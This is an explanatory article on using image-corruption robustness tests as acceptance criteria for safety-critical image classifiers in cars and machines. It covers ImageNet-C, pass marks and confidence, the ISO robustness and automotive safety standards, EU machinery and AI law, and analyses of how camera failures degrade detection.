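# Corruption robustness tests as acceptance criteria for safety-critical image classifiers

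## What a corruption test measures and what an acceptance test decides

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks. Developers adjust millions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until it labels a large collection of example pictures correctly. They do not write rules for recognising a stop sign. Car makers use classifiers to read road signs, and factories use them to sort good parts from faulty ones.

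Cameras on vehicles and machines get dirty, age and lose data, so whoever approves an image classifier for one wants to know how it handles degraded images. A corruption test is one way to find out. The tester artificially degrades images, feeds them to the classifier and counts the correct answers.

### One stop sign, clean and noisy

A classifier receives a photograph of a stop sign, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, and correctly labels it "stop sign". Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered photographs it labels correctly. If it labels 970 out of 1,000 correctly, its clean accuracy is 97 per cent.

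Salt-and-pepper noise is a form of impulse noise that turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. If it replaces 5 per cent of the pixels, about 2,500 of the photograph's 50,000, a person still sees a stop sign. This makes the noise a corruption, a change to an image that is chosen without knowledge of the classifier and leaves the correct label unchanged. Its severity is the strength setting, here the share of pixels replaced. If the classifier gets 910 of the thousand noisy photographs right, its accuracy at this severity is 91 per cent and its performance drop is 6 percentage points.

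The best-known collection of corruptions is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to photographs from ImageNet, a large public set of labelled pictures. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy compression. One of them is a colour version of impulse noise, and its only physical justification is a remark that bit errors can cause it, which is weak support for a test that might decide which classifiers go into cars.

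The condition that the label stays unchanged becomes doubtful at the highest severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as running "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of vision models, leaves out severity 5 because the object often disappears from view. It is unfair to expect a classifier to find a label that no person could identify from the image. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) tested about 2,000 people on degraded pictures of cars and estimated how much change people tolerate before their recognition measurably worsens. They argue that a classifier's performance should not fall within that range either.

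### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over a set of corruption functions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x* an image with correct label *y* from the distribution *D* of ordinary images, and *c* a corruption from the set *C*. The formula gives the fraction of images that the classifier still labels correctly after they are corrupted, averaged over the corruptions in *C*.

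The ImageNet-C summary score weights all fifteen corruptions equally, whereas the definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Suppose a classifier scores 91 per cent under impulse noise and 80 per cent in fog. Equal weights give an average of 85.5 per cent, but if fog occurs nine times as often as impulse noise, the average is 81.1 per cent. Real frequencies are hard to obtain. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed the ways each part of a vehicle camera can fail, but could not assign credible risk ratings to the individual failures because the reference data did not exist.

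Adversarial robustness, the more famous measure, replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Now δ is a small change added to the image, *b* is a limit on its size, and the score is the accuracy that remains under the most damaging change within the limit. Read literally, the formula uses the single δ that does the most harm across all images, but attackers usually compute a new one for each image. An adversarial example made from a photo of a stop sign may look identical to the original. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) points out that effective adversarial noise depends on knowledge of a specific model, whereas fog or sensor noise is the same for every model.

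A good result on ordinary degradation is weak evidence that a classifier can resist adversarial attacks. Adversarial Logit Pairing is a training method designed as a defence against adversarial examples, and other researchers soon got round it. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made one network change its answer 41 per cent less often under small everyday disturbances.

Anyone can estimate an average from a random sample. A random sample is almost useless for finding a minimum, because the worst change is one of an enormous number of possible changes and the sample will almost never include it. The efficient way to search for it is to follow the gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the score for "stop sign", and computing the gradient requires the model's weights.

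A corruption test involves no search, so it needs no gradient. It uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, and is commonly called a gradient-free or black-box test. Some attacks also work without the weights, by trial and error, so these names describe the tester's access to the classifier rather than the kind of change made to the image.

Testing without access to a model's internals suits a buyer or a test house, since suppliers of commercial models mostly don't provide that access. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an early demonstration by Hosseini and colleagues, who in 2017 used impulse noise to defeat Google's Cloud Vision, an online service that outsiders can use without seeing the weights. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, base a certification scheme on this kind of access. They note that after a software update a test body need only sample the new version again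 under the old conditions. Their statistical method needs the classifier's confidence scores, but counting correct answers requires only its predicted labels.

### Ranking, repairing and accepting

People use corruption results to rank models, find weaknesses and decide whether a product is acceptable. The figures may be the same for all three purposes, but what makes them good evidence differs a great deal.

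ImageNet-C is a tool for ranking classifiers. Its summary score divides a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the fifteen ratios. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores 76.7 per cent, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. That ratio does not measure how often it would miss a stop sign. The ranking can also change with the formula. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared how far each network falls from its own clean accuracy, ResNet-50, which starts with higher accuracy, lost more and scored 105 per cent, slightly worse than AlexNet.

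Researchers still usually use corruption tests to rank models. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) orders medical image classifiers by their mean rank across seven datasets, with separate results for clean images, corruptions and two kinds of attack, and states that the reported spread is not formal uncertainty quantification. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 conference papers on language and vision and found that most gave single figures without error bars. It also separates the question of whether a model is better than an alternative from the question of whether it is good enough. People often confuse the two, but the best of five classifiers may still be unsafe to use on the road.

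A developer looking for weaknesses reads the same results one corruption at a time. ResNet-50 makes 57 per cent as many errors as AlexNet under changed brightness and 89 per cent as many under frosted-glass blur, which suggests where to work next. Ceccarelli and Secci ran six object detectors on images from 130 simulated failure settings to learn which camera faults harm detection most. This use of the tests needs no pass mark. But once the developer has trained on the images, they are no longer independent evidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions because the scores then overstate robustness. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) are stricter, arguing in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that the measurement is invalid even if the engineers only know the test images.

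Acceptance is a decision about one product. ISTQB's glossary for software testers defines *acceptance criteria* as the criteria a component must satisfy before a customer or other authorised body accepts it. *Acceptance Criteria (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, places them in the procurement specification, so that the supplier knows them before delivery. An acceptance criterion for a classifier must contain a pass mark, a domain and a statement of confidence, which is close to the list Nessler and colleagues give.

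The pass mark has to be set before the test because a tester who has already seen a score of 91 per cent will find reasons why 90 is enough. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a draft standard on statistical robustness tests for neural networks, requires the organisation to determine the threshold before the assessment. ISO lists the draft's voting stage as closed. In Levy and Perl's view, the threshold is a judgement about tolerable risk, so nobody can derive it from the system's behaviour or leave it to the developer.

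The domain is the set of conditions for which the result holds. For a sign reader, it would include the camera's resolution, the countries, the lighting, and the corruptions and their strengths. Nessler and colleagues want the domain described precisely enough for an outside engineer to collect a random sample from it. Levy and Perl would also weight each disturbance by exposure, so that constant sensor noise counts in full and a scratched lens counts only as often as it happens. They concede that if the domain is badly defined, the certificate is formally correct but protects nobody.

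Confidence matters because a thousand photographs are only a sample. With 910 right, the true accuracy plausibly lies between about 89 and 93 per cent, so a pass mark of 90 falls inside that range. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the British body that accredits test laboratories, calls a pass or fail that ignores such uncertainty "worthless". One remedy is a guard band, a safety margin between the required value and the value the tester must measure. Here the tester would require a measured accuracy of roughly 92 per cent before accepting that the true figure is at least 90.

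The ISO draft's rule for performance drops is weak because it makes no allowance for sampling error. A system counts as robust if the measured drop is below the threshold. A laboratory following UKAS's guidance would have to agree on an allowance with its customer.

ImageNet-C as published has no pass mark and no application domain. Its overall score averages over a thousand categories, including toucans and pelicans. Its images are also public and fixed. Nessler and colleagues argue that a fixed set is fine for comparing learning methods but cannot certify a product, because nobody can rule out that some of its images were used in training. A test house can still use the code that produces the corruptions, which works just as well on new photographs from the roads where the buyer will use the classifier.

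### From the lens to the brakes

A corruption test alters finished images, whereas real faults start earlier in the chain of components that ends with the classifier.

Light from the stop sign first passes through the lens, where dirt, ice and scratches can degrade the image. It then passes through the colour filter. A camera's light-sensitive cells do not distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of filter patches, typically one red, one blue and two green in every block of four. Behind the filter, the image sensor converts the light at each cell into an electrical charge and the charge into a number. The image signal processor (ISP) turns these raw numbers into a picture. It estimates each pixel's two missing colours from the neighbouring cells, reduces noise, corrects lens distortion and often compresses the result. A data link carries the picture to the computer that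 runs the classifier.

Many vehicles depart from this simple order. In *SoK*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe a chain in which the sensor chip does some of the processing, often including correcting defective pixels, and sends the partly processed data over a cable to an ISP at the other end. According to *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021), the ISP is usually a hardware engine, for example one built into the vehicle's main computer chip.

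In the running example, the effect of a bit flip depends on whether it happens before or after the ISP. If a bit flips on a link that carries finished, uncompressed pixels, the classifier receives one wrong pixel value, much as in the salt-and-pepper test. If it flips before the ISP, the wrong value goes through colour estimation and noise reduction, which may spread it to neighbouring pixels or remove it.

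A wrong label causes harm only if something acts on it. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times and may also have it on a map, so one wrong label may not cause harm. Levy and Perl envisage a monitor that detects when conditions leave the certified range and starts a fallback manoeuvre. The ISO draft allows for robustness by organisational means, such as handing control to an operator, in which case the tester may need to measure how reliably the system detects the disturbance. Hu and colleagues call an image change safety-related only if it can lead to a hazard in a real application. After testing their detectors on still pictures, Ceccarelli and Secci injected the same kinds of failure into the front camera of a simulated self-driving car, where each decision changes what the camera records next.

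## What standards and laws for cars and machines require

The main standards and laws now in force for cars and machines mostly leave the manufacturer to choose the corruptions and the pass mark, and to justify both. None of them sets a minimum accuracy on corrupted images, lists the corruptions a classifier must be tested on, or makes a benchmark score sufficient for certification.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a tester can skip a recommendation and still claim to have followed the standard.

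### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, come closest to setting rules for corruption tests. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), surveys the available methods and imposes no requirements. Part 2, a full standard (ISO, 2023), covers formal methods, which are used to seek a mathematical proof that a network has a given robustness property.

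Part 3 covers statistical tests, which include corruption tests. It is still a draft, dated 8 December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, the latest step in ISO's record. A buyer can already copy the draft's rules into a contract, but the wording may change.

Under the draft, before the classifier exists, the organisation specifies the perturbations that the system must withstand ("perturbation" is the draft's wider term, which includes adversarial changes). ISO recommends a formal description of their type, variability and intensity, with a justification. It also recommends working from the top down, by dividing the intended surroundings into conditions such as weather, lighting and road condition. Field data can later reveal perturbations that the organisation did not anticipate.

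Salt-and-pepper noise is easy to describe as turning up to 5 per cent of pixels, chosen at random, black or white in the finished image. Justifying its use in a test is harder, because the draft describes test noise as representing disturbances that can realistically occur where the system operates. The tester therefore needs some evidence that the system's camera produces such images. The draft's examples for images, none of which is compulsory, include Gaussian noise (small random changes to every pixel), lighting and weather, but not salt-and-pepper noise.

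Thresholds also need a justification, and the rule that they must be set before the test has a loophole. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start may set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A developer could measure a prototype, find a drop of 6 percentage points and set the limit at 7. This would satisfy the draft, but the limit would be based on the classifier's existing performance rather than the performance needed on the road. Levy and Perl reject this way of setting a threshold.

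During testing, the organisation must examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then in "meaningful" combinations. This limit matters because the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifteen corruptions at five severities make 75 single settings, but 2,625 settings for pairs of different corruptions. Darkness with sensor noise is an obvious pair to test, since a camera amplifies its signal, and the noise in it, in poor light.

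Each part of the domain must meet its own threshold, so a good score under impulse noise cannot make up for a poor one in fog. The organisation must also document any tool or algorithm it uses to alter the images, which for this test means the noise generator.

Engineers often shrink a network to fit a vehicle's computer, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals, and the rounding can change some labels. After such a change in arithmetic, ISO also recommends a statistical check that the thresholds still hold, but a recommendation seems too weak for a product that brakes a car. A supplier that runs the check must consider the effect on each operation inside the network, where applicable. An outside tester cannot see those operations but can run the whole corruption test on the hardware that the buyer will receive.

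After release, the organisation must regularly collect representative data from actual use and test the network against the same thresholds. The draft ties the frequency to the risk but gives no interval.

### Two ways to pass

The draft's first main pass rule limits the drop in performance. Under the second rule, each image is a separate test with a condition, such as "the label stays the same when noise appears", and the system passes if the percentage of failed tests is below the threshold.

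The same results can pass the rule on performance drop and fail the one on stability. Take the classifier that labels 970 of 1,000 photographs correctly when they are clean and 910 when they are noisy. Suppose the noise makes 65 correct labels wrong and 5 wrong labels correct, and swaps one wrong label for another on 10 more photographs. Accuracy drops by 6 percentage points, but the label changes on 80 photographs, a failure rate of 8 per cent. If the limits are a drop of 7 percentage points and a failure rate of 7 per cent, the classifier passes the first rule and fails the second.

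Either rule can favour a bad classifier when used alone. A classifier that gets 80 per cent right on clean images and 78 per cent on noisy ones has a drop of only 2 points, although it misreads far more signs than the classifier above. One that calls a stop sign "speed limit 50" both with and without noise passes the stability test for that image. A buyer therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy. Because the stability test compares two outputs and needs no correct labels, a tester can run it on hours of unlabelled road footage.

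Neither rule sets a numerical threshold. The organisation must derive one from the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. The draft has a similar rule, also without a number, for methods that estimate the probability of a failure. For two more specialised measures, ISO recommends using the results only to compare networks.

### Cars: broken parts and working parts that fall short

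For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers systems that perform badly although nothing is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to components that use AI.

ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the standard requires evidence down to individual software components, including their safety requirements and test results.

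A hazard analysis determines how strict the work must be. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how likely the situation is to arise) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avert harm). A table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table, which is equivalent to adding the three ratings. If all three are at least 1, a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), which is not an ASIL.

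If a car's camera misses a stop sign and the car drives past it, a fatal collision is possible (severity 3). Cars encounter stop signs frequently (exposure 4), and an attentive driver can normally brake (controllability 2). These ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. With no driver to step in, the controllability rating rises to 3 and the level to ASIL D. Neither level specifies a required accuracy. The numerical targets that ISO 26262 suggests for random hardware failures do not cover a wrong label produced by working hardware.

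ISO 26262 assumes that the function is safe as long as it works as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF; ISO, 2022), covers the cases where that assumption fails. The causes it lists include a lack of robustness to "sensor input variations", which is very nearly what a corruption test measures. A circumstance that sets off such a weakness is called a triggering condition, and the standard includes injecting potential triggering conditions among its examples of verification. Adding noise to test images fits that description if the noise resembles something that happens on the road.

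In ISO 21448, an "acceptance criterion" expresses the absence of unreasonable risk, usually for the whole vehicle, such as one accident per X kilometres. The term can mislead a tester, because the standard's closer equivalent to a pass mark is a "validation target", such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours. The standard itself uses the letters X and Y, which the manufacturer has to replace with numbers.

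A QM rating does not by itself exempt a supplier's component from such testing. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, analysed what happens if a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads switches on by mistake. The hazard was rated QM under ISO 26262, but under ISO 21448 the same hazard, with a severity of 2 and a controllability of 2, still required an assessment of the remaining risk. They note that image preprocessing units are often rated QM too, so part of the chain between the lens and the classifier may have escaped close scrutiny.

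ISO (2024) published the third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024 and already lists it for revision. A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements such as a trained model. In the final draft of August 2024, ISO (2024) explained that the document sets no detailed requirements for products because AI has too many uses and the technology changes too fast. The manufacturer must instead build an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough, with test results as part of the evidence.

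*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this as an open gap in method, because the specification states what to achieve but not how to verify or quantify it. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over. A tester who wants to know whether 90 per cent is enough may therefore find no required figure for either the component or the vehicle.

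A degraded camera can fall under several of these texts at once:

| What goes wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Ice covers the lens of a healthy camera | ISO 21448 |
| A memory fault changes pixel values | ISO 26262 |
| Electromagnetic interference disturbs the data link | ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, as well as standards on interference |
| The classifier misreads the degraded image although it runs as designed | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

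When bit flips speckle an image of a stop sign and the classifier misreads it, there are two separate problems. The flipped bits are a fault, which engineers working to ISO 26262 try to prevent or detect, for instance with a checksum on the link. The misreading is a weakness of the classifier, and the corruption test measures only that. The teams responsible for these problems can easily assume that the other has dealt with the noise. BSI, the British standards body, draws such a boundary in its traffic-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800, leaving hardware failures to be handled elsewhere.

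### Machines: an outside assessor but no number

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will cover machines sold in the EU. It takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe.

Under the regulation, makers of safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" cannot certify them alone, even if they follow a published standard. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised, must take part in the assessment. A camera that stops a robot when it recognises a person performs a safety function, but one that picks out dented tins normally does not, so the rule does not normally cover it.

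It is unclear whether the term "self-evolving" covers a classifier whose weights no longer change after delivery. The term can be read to include any behaviour that a system has learned from data, or only systems that continue learning in use. A manufacturer would benefit from settling this with a notified body before planning the tests.

The regulation requires control systems to withstand operating stresses and outside influences, but it doesn't specify any image corruptions or an accuracy figure. If oil mist or welding flashes could blind the camera, the manufacturer must identify this in its own risk assessment and choose a suitable test.

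On 27 July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products that must meet the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act directly. Under the *European Union's Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These additions must reflect the AI Act's own requirements, but EUROGIP cautions that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Machine builders will work under the new Machinery Regulation without its AI rules for up to eighteen months.

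### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Backup and fail-safe plans can count towards robustness. The article lists adversarial examples as a security threat but does not mention noise, blur or fog, and it sets no numerical thresholds.

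The Digital Omnibus also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the EU AI Act lists, which include safety components for managing road traffic (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The date for AI inside regulated products is August 2028.

Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to a sign reader in a car or a person detector on a machine. It has never covered cars directly. The Act only requires the Commission to take the requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Commission's duty for machinery is stricter and has a deadline.

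The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on the draft standard prEN 18229-2, which is meant to add technical detail to the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15. Once the Commission has cited a finished version in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. This presumption does not apply to a draft, and any threshold in the draft could still change.

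EUROGIP reports that, until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, machine builders may rely on those cited under the AI Act, as far as these cover the relevant safety requirements.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but a good benchmark score is not enough for certification. An assessment under the Act also covers risk management, training data and human oversight, which classification accuracy does not measure.

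## Choosing the corruptions from the ways a camera fails

The best justification for a corruption is that the product's own camera can produce such images, either because a part has failed or because of something in front of the lens. The tester can work this out before the test in four steps:

1. List the ways each part of the camera can fail.
2. Work out what each failure does to the finished image.
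3. Strike out the failures that leave no image, and those that the vehicle or machine reliably detects by other means.
4. For each failure that remains, choose a corruption that has the same effect.

Ice can form on the lens of a sign-reading camera. Thick ice blocks the view, and a blocked-lens monitor should detect it. Thin ice makes the image patchy, but a person can still find the stop sign, so thin ice stays on the list of conditions to test. The matching corruption overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice on the test photographs.

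A failure that the tester excludes from the tests can still cause harm. In a hazard log for a self-driving vehicle in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), losing the camera image leads to an emergency stop, and too many needless stops are also a hazard. The log recommends checking that the camera feed is live and that the image is good enough. These monitors need their own test evidence. Most failures also vary in severity, and a monitor that easily recognises a completely black image may miss a very dark one. The tests should therefore include corruptions up to the severity at which the monitor reliably intervenes.

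### What can go wrong in each part

Reliability engineers call this kind of list a failure mode and effects analysis. It normally ends by ranking the failures by how likely and how serious they are. Ceccarelli and Secci did one for a car's front camera. They had no data for the ranking, so they measured how the failures affected driving software instead.

Researchers found 26 camera failures. Seven affect only the lens: wrong brightness from a broken shutter or iris, blur, a broken stabiliser, scratches, dirt, flare and raindrops. Another seven, including condensation, ice, sand and salt water, can affect both the lens and the camera body, and an electrical overload can damage the body's electronics. A faulty colour filter gives wrong colours. The sensor can develop dead pixels, dark bands or bright lines, or collect dust. The image signal processor (ISP) can stop altogether or fail at one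 of its jobs, such as demosaicing, which estimates each pixel's missing colours.

Ceccarelli and Secci then cut the list to 15. They dropped overload, water damage and a dead ISP because these usually leave no image, and heat, sand and salt water because their effects vary too much to simulate. They also dropped wind damage and the bright lines caused by lidar lasers damaging the sensor, because they judged both to be very rare. They left out uncorrected lens distortion because their test images did not come from a wide-angle lens. They merged the broken stabiliser with blur, and dust on the sensor with dirt, because the images look alike.

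Some of these cuts make sense for an experiment but not for an acceptance test. A camera beside a furnace can overheat even if no one can predict how the picture will change. Its tester could represent heat by its known effects, such as loss of focus when the lubricant in the lens evaporates. Lens distortion should go back on the list for parking cameras, which often have wide-angle lenses.

The 15 remaining failures became 130 settings, including 36 for dirt, 25 for blur and only one for failed demosaicing. Dirt and blur would make up nearly half of an average over all 130, which is a good reason to give each failure its own pass mark.

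### Which failures did the most damage

Ceccarelli and Secci applied the settings to road images from KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and used them to test six object detectors, which find objects in an image and draw a box around each. Four detectors use a single camera and were tested on 480 images. The other two use a pair of stereo cameras and were tested on 500 image pairs, in which the researchers altered the images from only one camera.

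The score is average precision for cars. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars it finds. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least 70 per cent. A more cautious detector usually has higher precision and lower recall, so the score averages precision over 40 levels of recall. On clean images the six detectors scored between 86 and 90 per cent.

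The table gives the range of scores across detectors, in per cent, for four of the failures. "Average" is a detector's mean score over all settings of a failure, and "worst" is its lowest.

| Failure | Single camera: average | Single camera: worst | Stereo: average | Stereo: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | 84–88 | 74–78 | 90 | 88–89 |
| Scratched lens | 82–87 | 60–72 | 89 | 81–87 |
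| Raindrops on the lens | 67–74 | 21–41 | 84–87 | 71–81 |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | 10–31 | 1–14 | 43–61 | 24–38 |

Chromatic aberration did the most consistent damage. It puts coloured fringes around objects because a lens bends each colour of light differently, and the ISP normally removes them. Even the milder of the two simulated levels, without added blur, cut one detector's score from 87 to 23 per cent. The stereo detectors also estimate each car's position in three dimensions, and their scores on that task fell from 71 and 58 per cent to below 10.

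Removing the effect of the colour filter pushed most detectors below 10 per cent. None of them had been trained on altered colours. Strong changes in brightness also lowered scores sharply. No detector scored above 60 per cent at a blur level where a person can still make out the cars. Ice and condensation severely reduced scores when they covered much of the picture.

The result for failed demosaicing is hard to interpret because the simulation doubled the height and width of each image, and some detectors could not process the larger format. All four single-camera detectors scored zero, one stereo detector crashed and the other still reached 89 per cent. A real fault in the image signal processor might leave the image size unchanged.

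The ranking of the failures also depends on how strongly the researchers simulated each one. They chose two levels of chromatic aberration and 36 pictures of dirt, but had no measurements from failed cameras to show that these are equally likely or equally bad. Although the experiment is good evidence that colour fringes can ruin detection, it only weakly supports the conclusion that they are a bigger danger on the road than dirt.

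Dead pixels and black lines did the least harm. Ceccarelli and Secci blackened 1, 50, 200 or 500 random pixels, or drew either one vertical black line or one vertical and two horizontal lines. The largest loss across these six settings was 4 percentage points, when 500 dead pixels lowered a detector built on ResNet-50 from 88 to 84 per cent. A KITTI image has about 465,000 pixels, so 500 are 0.1 per cent of it, a fiftieth of the share in the salt-and-pepper example. The three lines blacken more than five times as many pixels as the 500 dead pixels but caused no greater loss.

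Scattered dots may be worse than lines, but a difference of a few points could be chance. With the single vertical line, one stereo detector's three-dimensional score rose from 58 to 63 per cent, even though a dead line does not improve a camera.

### The same failures while driving

Ceccarelli and Secci next tested 17 of the settings in the CARLA driving simulator. At each step, the driving program plotted a path from one front-camera image and the car's speed. It drove 150 routes with clean images and 150 with each failure, about 80 simulated hours in all. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

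Clean images led to 4 collisions, a single dead pixel to 5 and banding to 6. The worst results came from a black image, blur, noise, condensation and a scratched lens. Most collisions happened in turns. The car still completed some straight routes with a black image, because it drove straight ahead and nothing was in the way. A count of successful runs can therefore overstate how well the car drives when its camera fails.

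Scratches were among the worst failures in the driving test, although most of the detectors had tolerated them. That test used only one picture of a scratch, and a scratch across the middle of the road matters more than one in the sky. Neither ranking can replace a test of the actual product.

The evidence on dead pixels is mixed. Ceccarelli and Secci call the driving program robust to 200 dead pixels, about 0.3 per cent of each small image, yet later cite the collisions in that setting as proof that slight changes can affect driving. The program's training had included images with missing pixels, so a program trained without them might do worse.

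### A checklist that includes the scene

A failure analysis of the camera misses problems outside it, such as low sun or a reflection in a shop window. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, presents a checklist that covers problems both inside and outside the camera. It adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which experts combine each property of a system with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", and ask what each combination could mean.

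They divided the path from light to result into seven locations: light sources, the medium (usually air), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Combining the 52 properties of these locations with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations, which the experts took a year to work through. They produced 947 entries, because one combination can have several meanings. Zendel's later *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* puts the number at over 1,000. For example, "exposure" with "less" gives a shutter time shorter than expected, and so an underexposed image with missing detail. "Aperture" with "as well as" gives a reflection inside the lens that the software may mistake for an object.

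Not every entry in the list needs testing. For stereo vision, six experts ruled out 552 entries as irrelevant and could not decide on 106, which left 289. They then looked for these 289 in three public datasets and found 76 in KITTI, more than in either of the others. All three datasets largely lacked effects of the sensor, of the medium, and of several light sources acting together. Even a large amount of ordinary road footage is therefore a poor substitute for simulated camera faults.

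The checklist entries pick out difficult images. Zendel and colleagues marked the hazards in a set of images and ran six stereo algorithms on those images. In every case, the marked areas had an error rate 1.05 to 2.23 times that of the whole image. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel et al. (2017) repeated the exercise with nine algorithms and a checklist made for stereo vision, and again found that images with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. Neither result shows that the list is complete, and Zendel and colleagues expect to extend it as systems fail in use. Hu and colleagues cite the checklist in their work on limits based on human vision.

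For a car's camera, it makes sense to use the failure analysis for broken parts and CV-HAZOP for difficult scenes. A tester can check the combined list against a newer inventory of camera, lidar and radar faults, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). It sorts faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The combinations are a useful addition because Ceccarelli and Secci tested only one failure at a time. The accompanying software can simulate 41 camera faults at four severities. Possenti and colleagues illustrated the simulated faults on real driving data but did not compare them with images from broken cameras.

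### Cause, appearance and strength

Camera failures that look alike can still need different tests, because a classifier that handles one may fail on another. A lens out of focus, a moving camera and an ISP that smooths too much all produce blur, but motion blur has a direction and focus blur depends on distance.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each corruption by its cause and, separately, by its visual effect. The four causes, in the order of the image's path, are the environment, the sensor and optics, the image signal processor (with any later compression), and the transfer of data through the system. The eleven effects include noise, blur, wrong colours, obstruction and changes over time. The paper combines causes and effects into twelve groups, such as noise from the sensor or obstruction from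 the environment. A tester can use these groups to find gaps in a test plan, such as one that has five kinds of blur but no data-transfer faults.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the assignments are conventions, because many effects have mixed causes. For example, they place impulse noise under the sensor, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute it to bit errors, which can also happen on the data link.

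Their more important contribution for an acceptance test is to measure severity. They took 59 corruptions from three collections: 19 in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 that imitate damaged cameras and electronics. Each has five levels. They applied every level to 5,000 photographs and compared the results with the originals, using three measures. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

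$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixel values of the two images, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. PSNR falls by 10 decibels when the MSE becomes ten times as large, so a lower PSNR means a stronger change. Of the other two measures, SSIM compares the structure of the images, and LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from them.

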